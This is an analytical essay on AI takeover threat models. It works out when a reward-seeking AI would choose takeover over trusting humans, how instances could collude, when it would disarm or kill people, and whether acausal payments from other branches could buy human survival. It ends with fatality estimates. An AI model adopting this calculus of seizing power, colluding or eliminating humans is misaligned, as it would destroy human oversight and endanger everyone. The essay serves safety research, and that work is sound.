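How long the deal holds depends on how long the AI wants its reward to last. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance each year that humans go on paying, and that once they stop they never start again. If the AI wants its register full for $n$ years, then by trusting them it can expect to have it full for this share of the time:

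$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} 0.999^k.$$

Over ten years that is about 99.5%, but over a thousand years it is only 63%. If a takeover would keep the register full throughout, the AI planning a thousand years ahead prefers to attempt one once its chance of success passes 63%, even though the humans are very reliable from year to year.

The main reason to think an AI with easily satisfied wants might still seize power is what Redwood Research calls outcome enforcement. For a capable enough AI, taking what it wants by force and guarding it becomes more reliable than depending on people, who are unpredictable and would be living through a chaotic change in the balance of power. People might also build far stronger AIs that have no interest in keeping the promises people made to the first one.

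The argument is weaker for an AI that wants reward only on the current episode, because few episodes are long enough for it to take over the world. Redwood Research is also somewhat sceptical about this case, and suggests keeping episodes small. An AI whose whole task is to advance AI research has much more scope for a takeover than one asked to make a single part of training more efficient on a limited budget. But selfish instances might still cooperate. If one of them acquired a more ambitious goal, it could promise the others a high reward for their help. They would have good reason to believe it, because keeping the promise would take few resources once it had won.

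Satiation can therefore delay a takeover by a reward-seeker but probably can't prevent one indefinitely. Redwood Research presents it as a way to get through a dangerous period. It is most useful while an AI is clever enough to do valuable safety research but would probably fail if it tried to take over.

After a takeover, the AI has very little use for Earth. This is often a reason for hope, since it means that leaving people alone costs the AI almost nothing. It also means that people have no value to the AI that could outweigh even a very slight danger from them. Let $a$ be the chance that the AI eventually loses its register because it left people alive, and $b$ the chance that it loses it because it tried to kill them, perhaps because the fighting damages a power station. It spares them if

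$$a < b.$$

If $a$ is one in a billion and $b$ is two in a billion, the register AI spares everyone, but it kills everyone if the two values are swapped. It would therefore kill everyone for an extra one-in-a-billion chance of reward, whereas a paperclip maximiser would need to gain a planet's worth of paperclips to make the killing worthwhile.

The AI can also change $a$. It could take away people's weapons and computers and leave them to farm, which might be safer than killing them or leaving them as they were. They would survive, though most people would consider the outcome grim.

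Under the assumptions of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, the AI would leave people without enough energy to grow food. An AI with such a small goal could use so much energy because no register is ever perfectly safe. If doubling its energy supply cuts the remaining risk from one in a trillion to one in two trillion, the AI should double it, because there is nothing else it would rather do with the energy. This reasoning assumes that the AI wants its reward for a very long time and that extra energy keeps making the register safer. If the AI had to build many new machines to use that energy, and each machine might malfunction or turn against it, it would do better to stop at some point, and whether any sunlight was left for crops would depend on where it stopped.

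Premise 3 doesn't rule out payment from aliens in this universe. They could travel to Earth and offer to protect the AI's register, or agree not to attack it, in exchange for the humans. This is ordinary trade, so it could work on a pure reward-seeker. But Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away. An AI that wanted something to sell after such a long wait could store people's brain scans, which would be less dangerous to keep than the people.

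### An AI that wants something other than reward

If Turner is right that training usually produces AIs with goals other than reward, the objection to distant payment doesn't apply to most AIs, but payment still might not work. Turner's rubbish-collecting robot, for example, might want only its own building to be clean, in which case the distant humans couldn't pay it any more than they could pay the register AI.

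Even an AI with a universe-wide goal may be hard to pay. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* responds to a discussion in which Soares raises three obstacles.

**The payers don't know what to pay in.** Perhaps 1% of branches end up with a misaligned AI that wants paperclips, another 1% with one that wants giant gold obelisks, and so on, and the successful humans can't tell which AI killed their counterparts. One commenter under Matolcsi's post argues that if it takes 100 bits to specify what an AI wants, there are about $10^{30}$ possible goals, and paying ten planets for each would take far more planets than the reachable universe has.

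Matolcsi's answer is that nobody has to pay for all of them. The humans in each successful branch can pick one goal at random, using a quantum coin toss, so that different branches pay different AIs. Suppose the successful branches have total weight $W$, the branches where AIs win have total weight $L$, and $K$ goals are equally common among those AIs. The AIs that want paperclips hold $L/K$ of the weight, and each gives up one planet. The successful branches that pick paperclips hold $W/K$ of the weight, and each pays ten planets. The AIs come out ahead when

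$$10\,\frac{W}{K} > \frac{L}{K}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad 10W > L.$$

The number of goals cancels out. This seems a good answer as long as the humans choose from roughly the right list.

Soares doubted that they could. To know which AIs really arose in other branches, they would have to reconstruct a vast amount of history, and they might make nearly all their payments to AIs that are plausible but never existed. If only one payment in $2^{50}$ went to a real kind of AI, the left side of the inequality would shrink by that factor and the trade would fail. He thought 50 bits of leftover uncertainty was a generous guess and that the true figure could easily be 1,000.

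After a private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares withdrew this argument. Instead of imagining AIs, the payers could wait until another species in their own part of space was about to release a misaligned AI, and use that one as their sample. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was the sample would have reason to accept the offer. Soares still thinks this amounts to selling humanity to aliens, and that people should expect the result to be strange rather than nice.

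**The successful branches may have very little weight.** Soares's figure of 75 even-odds coincidences marks the point at which a civilisation would have to give up its whole universe for one star. He later explained that it wasn't an estimate of humanity's chances. How close humanity is to that point depends on when the branches separated. If they separated in the last moments before a takeover, he thinks the survivors' share is far smaller than 75 coincidences would make it. If they separated fifty years earlier, 75 coincidences are enough to change who was born, and humanity's chances are much better. But survivors in branches that separated earlier have more lost populations to care about, and less reason to choose this one.

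Matolcsi replies that those survivors also exist in more branches, so the ratio of saved worlds to lost ones is what matters. He and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, also argue from Soares's career. Soares presumably thinks his life's work lowers the risk of a takeover by at least one in ten billion, or he would do something else. Whether he was born depended on a little quantum randomness, so a little randomness a few decades ago can change humanity's chances by at least one in ten billion, which is a trillion times more than $2^{-75}$. Greenblatt concedes that the argument is untidy, because some of the uncertainty about whether Soares's work will help isn't quantum uncertainty. Soares agrees that worlds where his choices matter are the ones worth acting for, but he still guesses that a doomed Earth would need more than 75 lucky coincidences from now on.

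One in ten billion is still a very small weight. Whether it is enough depends on what the AI gives up by sparing people:

| What the AI does | Share of its universe it gives up | What the payers must give up at a weight of one in ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| Loses one planet | about 1 in $10^{22}$ | about a trillionth of their universe |
| Keeps people alive only as digital copies | 1 in a trillion | 1% of their universe |
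| Delays its expansion to keep people physically alive | 1 in a billion | ten universes |

The first row assumes about $10^{22}$ planets are within reach. The other two use rough figures from Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which treats a billionth as probably more than would be lost to the delay. The offer of ten planets for one therefore makes the trade look easier than it is, because a small set of successful branches could replace a lost planet but couldn't make up for the delay.

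Greenblatt suggests a way to bring in more payers. Civilisations that haven't yet built powerful AI don't know whether they will manage it safely, so they all have an interest in insuring one another. In his simplified case there are three planets, each with an independent 50% chance of a takeover, and on each of them people would give up a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed. They agree that any civilisation that succeeds will pay the AIs on the other planets to spare their makers. At least one succeeds with probability

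$$1 - \left(\tfrac12\right)^3 = 87.5\%,$$

so each population's chance of survival rises from 50% to 87.5%.

Soares objects that the failures probably aren't independent. If the problem is too hard for civilisations like ours, they will all fail. He compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a visible tumour who asks to join a cancer insurance pool. Others might help the smoker out of charity, but that wouldn't be insurance. Greenblatt answers that the pool would have welcomed the smoker at the age of ten. He also expects that, even in the worst tenth of the possibilities, more than one in a thousand of the civilisations that now look about as competent as ours will succeed.

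He cautiously estimates that evolved life ends up with 1% of all resources and devotes a millionth of that share to rescues. That comes to one part in a hundred million of all resources, about ten times what keeping people alive might take. The margin would disappear if the successful civilisations held 0.1% instead of 1%, or used most of their rescue resources on species closer to themselves. These figures show that the civilisations might have enough resources for the trade, but not that they probably do.

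**The payers may prefer to keep their resources.** Soares guesses that one large flourishing universe is worth more than two half-sized ones, partly because people enjoy being together. If so, the successful humans would gain nothing by giving up part of their universe so that people could survive in another.

Matolcsi answers that not everyone has to agree to pay. If people alive today each ended up with an equal share of the reachable universe, one hundred-millionth of it would equal the shares of 80 people. By Matolcsi's estimate, the AI would lose at most that much from a year's delay. It is hard to believe that fewer than 80 people in eight billion would want to pay. If success was less likely than failure, more people would have to contribute, but a small group could still cover it. Matolcsi also finds it odd to warn people that AI will kill their children and then call one hundred-millionth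 of the future too much to give up to save them.

Another commenter isn't sure that paying an AI is the best way for such people to spend their shares, because they could build or simulate a new Earth in their own universe instead. That would satisfy someone who wants a world like this one to exist, but it wouldn't save the particular people living here. Anyone who wants to save them has to pay the AI that can kill them.

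The thin branches look like the most serious of the three obstacles. Random choice deals fairly well with the variety of goals, and a few dozen willing payers can make up for everyone else's reluctance, but even willing payers can't help if they have too little to offer.

### An AI that mostly wants reward

Suppose an AI gives 99% of its weight to its own register and 1% to paperclips anywhere. These weights also need a scale for each part. Suppose the register part is the probability that the register stays full, and the paperclip part rises by 1 for every whole universe of paperclips, so a single planet of them adds almost nothing.

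Once it has taken over, this AI will want to spend some of its resources on defence. Suppose there are $10^{22}$ planets in reach, and that using $N$ of them for defence leaves a risk of $10^{-6}/N$ of losing the register. One more planet of defence lowers the risk by about $10^{-6}/N^2$, while the same planet made into paperclips adds $10^{-22}$ to the paperclip part. The AI switches to paperclips when

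$$0.99 \times \frac{10^{-6}}{N^2} = 0.01 \times 10^{-22},$$

which happens when $N$ is about a billion. It then turns the other 99.99999999999% of the planets into paperclips. An AI that puts 99% of its weight on reward could therefore treat nearly all of the universe exactly as a paperclip maximiser would.

That makes the AI open to distant payment, but sparing people must also leave its register nearly as safe as before. Let $k$ be the share of its universe that it gives up by sparing them, $X$ the share of a universe that the distant humans offer in paperclips, $p$ the AI's probability that sparing the humans secures the payment, and $\delta$ the extra risk to its register from living humans. The AI accepts when

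$$0.01\,(pX - k) > 0.99\,\delta, \quad\text{that is,}\quad pX > k + 99\,\delta.$$

A pure paperclip maximiser needs only $pX > k$. The extra term is the price of the AI's anxiety about its register. With $k$ at one billionth, $p$ at 50%, and branches of equal weight, the payers have to offer this much:

| Extra risk from living humans | Share of a universe the payers must offer | Number of people whose equal shares would cover it |
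|---|---|---|
| None | 2 billionths | 16 |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.2 billionths | 18 |
| 1 in a billion | 200 billionths | 1,600 |
| 1 in a million | 0.02% | 1.6 million |
| 1 in a thousand | 20% | 1.6 billion |
| 1 in a hundred | 198% | more than everyone |

At a risk of one in a trillion, the register makes hardly any difference, and the amount the payers must offer depends almost entirely on the 1%. At one in a million, they must offer about 100,000 times as much as they would if people posed no risk, though this is still a small part of what they own. Above roughly one in 200, even a whole universe isn't enough. If the successful branches have less weight than the others, the required share rises in proportion, and the last row in which the payers can offer enough moves up the table.

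The people on Earth could therefore improve their chances of survival more by posing no threat than the distant humans could by offering generous payment. This is of little help to people who are still trying to stay in control, but it suggests that an AI with this mixture of goals would probably disarm them before accepting any payment.

The same 1% makes the AI more dangerous in other ways. A pure register AI might have no use for distant galaxies, while this one wants them all and would have to start with Earth. Redwood Research raises a similar worry about satiation. If 90% of an AI's wants are easy to satisfy and 10% are ambitious, and developers satisfy the easy ones, the ambitious ones can then guide nearly everything it does. It would still be much more reluctant to risk getting caught than a purely ambitious AI, since it would lose what the developers give it. But developers who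 wanted to keep an AI under control would rather it had no paperclip component, even though that is the only part people in another universe could pay.

The result also depends on the AI adding its wants together in this way. If it put protecting its register first and used paperclips only to break ties, it would refuse any offer that added any risk to the register. Training might produce either kind of AI, and the two would look the same while earning reward.

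### How many people would die

The *Notes* give Greenblatt's rough estimates for a takeover by misaligned AIs of any kind. He guesses that about half of the people then alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance that everyone would. Three causes contribute:

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | How many people it kills |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's industrial expansion | 15% | about 30% on average |
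| The takeover itself | 5% | about 25% on average |
| An AI that wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | an 8% chance of killing many |

(The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone anyway.)

Payment matters mainly for deaths from industrial expansion. An AI that covers the planet in factories could boil the oceans or use up materials people need. Greenblatt thinks it is about 85% likely that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive through this, and about 20% likely that a small motive wouldn't be enough. For example, the AI might be too impatient to accept a delay, or several AIs might be racing one another. That leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He also sees a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which would help in some of the remaining cases.

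An AI's motive to spare humans could come from acausal trade, from caring a little about people itself, from thinking it might be in a simulation, or from expecting to meet aliens who would pay it to spare them. Greenblatt doesn't say how much of the 85% comes from each, so we can't tell how many lives depend on acausal trade. If every misaligned AI were a pure register AI, neither its own concern for people nor payment from other universes would contribute, and the 85% would have to come from simulations and aliens. But some of those AIs might not want to expand quickly, which would prevent some of the same deaths even without a motive to spare people.

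A commenter under the *Notes* disputes that an AI that cared slightly about people would give up a few resources for them. Someone who values a peach at \$5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI that cared a little about people and much more about galaxies might never give up a galaxy for them, even if it had billions. Greenblatt replies that by a small motive he means one strong enough to make the AI give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, and that many people have motives like this. Few of them would kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. The reply makes his estimate consistent, but the 85% now includes the uncertainty about whether the AI cares enough, since an AI with only a slight preference for people no longer counts. Distant payment avoids this problem because an AI that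 doesn't care about people at all would still get more of what it values by sparing them.

Greenblatt's figures give a rough limit on what payment could achieve. If it worked on every AI and prevented all the deaths from industrial expansion, but did nothing about the other causes, about 30% of people would still die on average, and the chance of extinction would still be about 9%. Most of those deaths would happen during the takeover, when the AI is in a hurry and could lose. Matolcsi admits that losing a few planets of payment for these deaths would hardly matter to an AI trying to win a universe before a rival does. Such an AI might well bomb the United States if that improved its chances, though it probably wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason.
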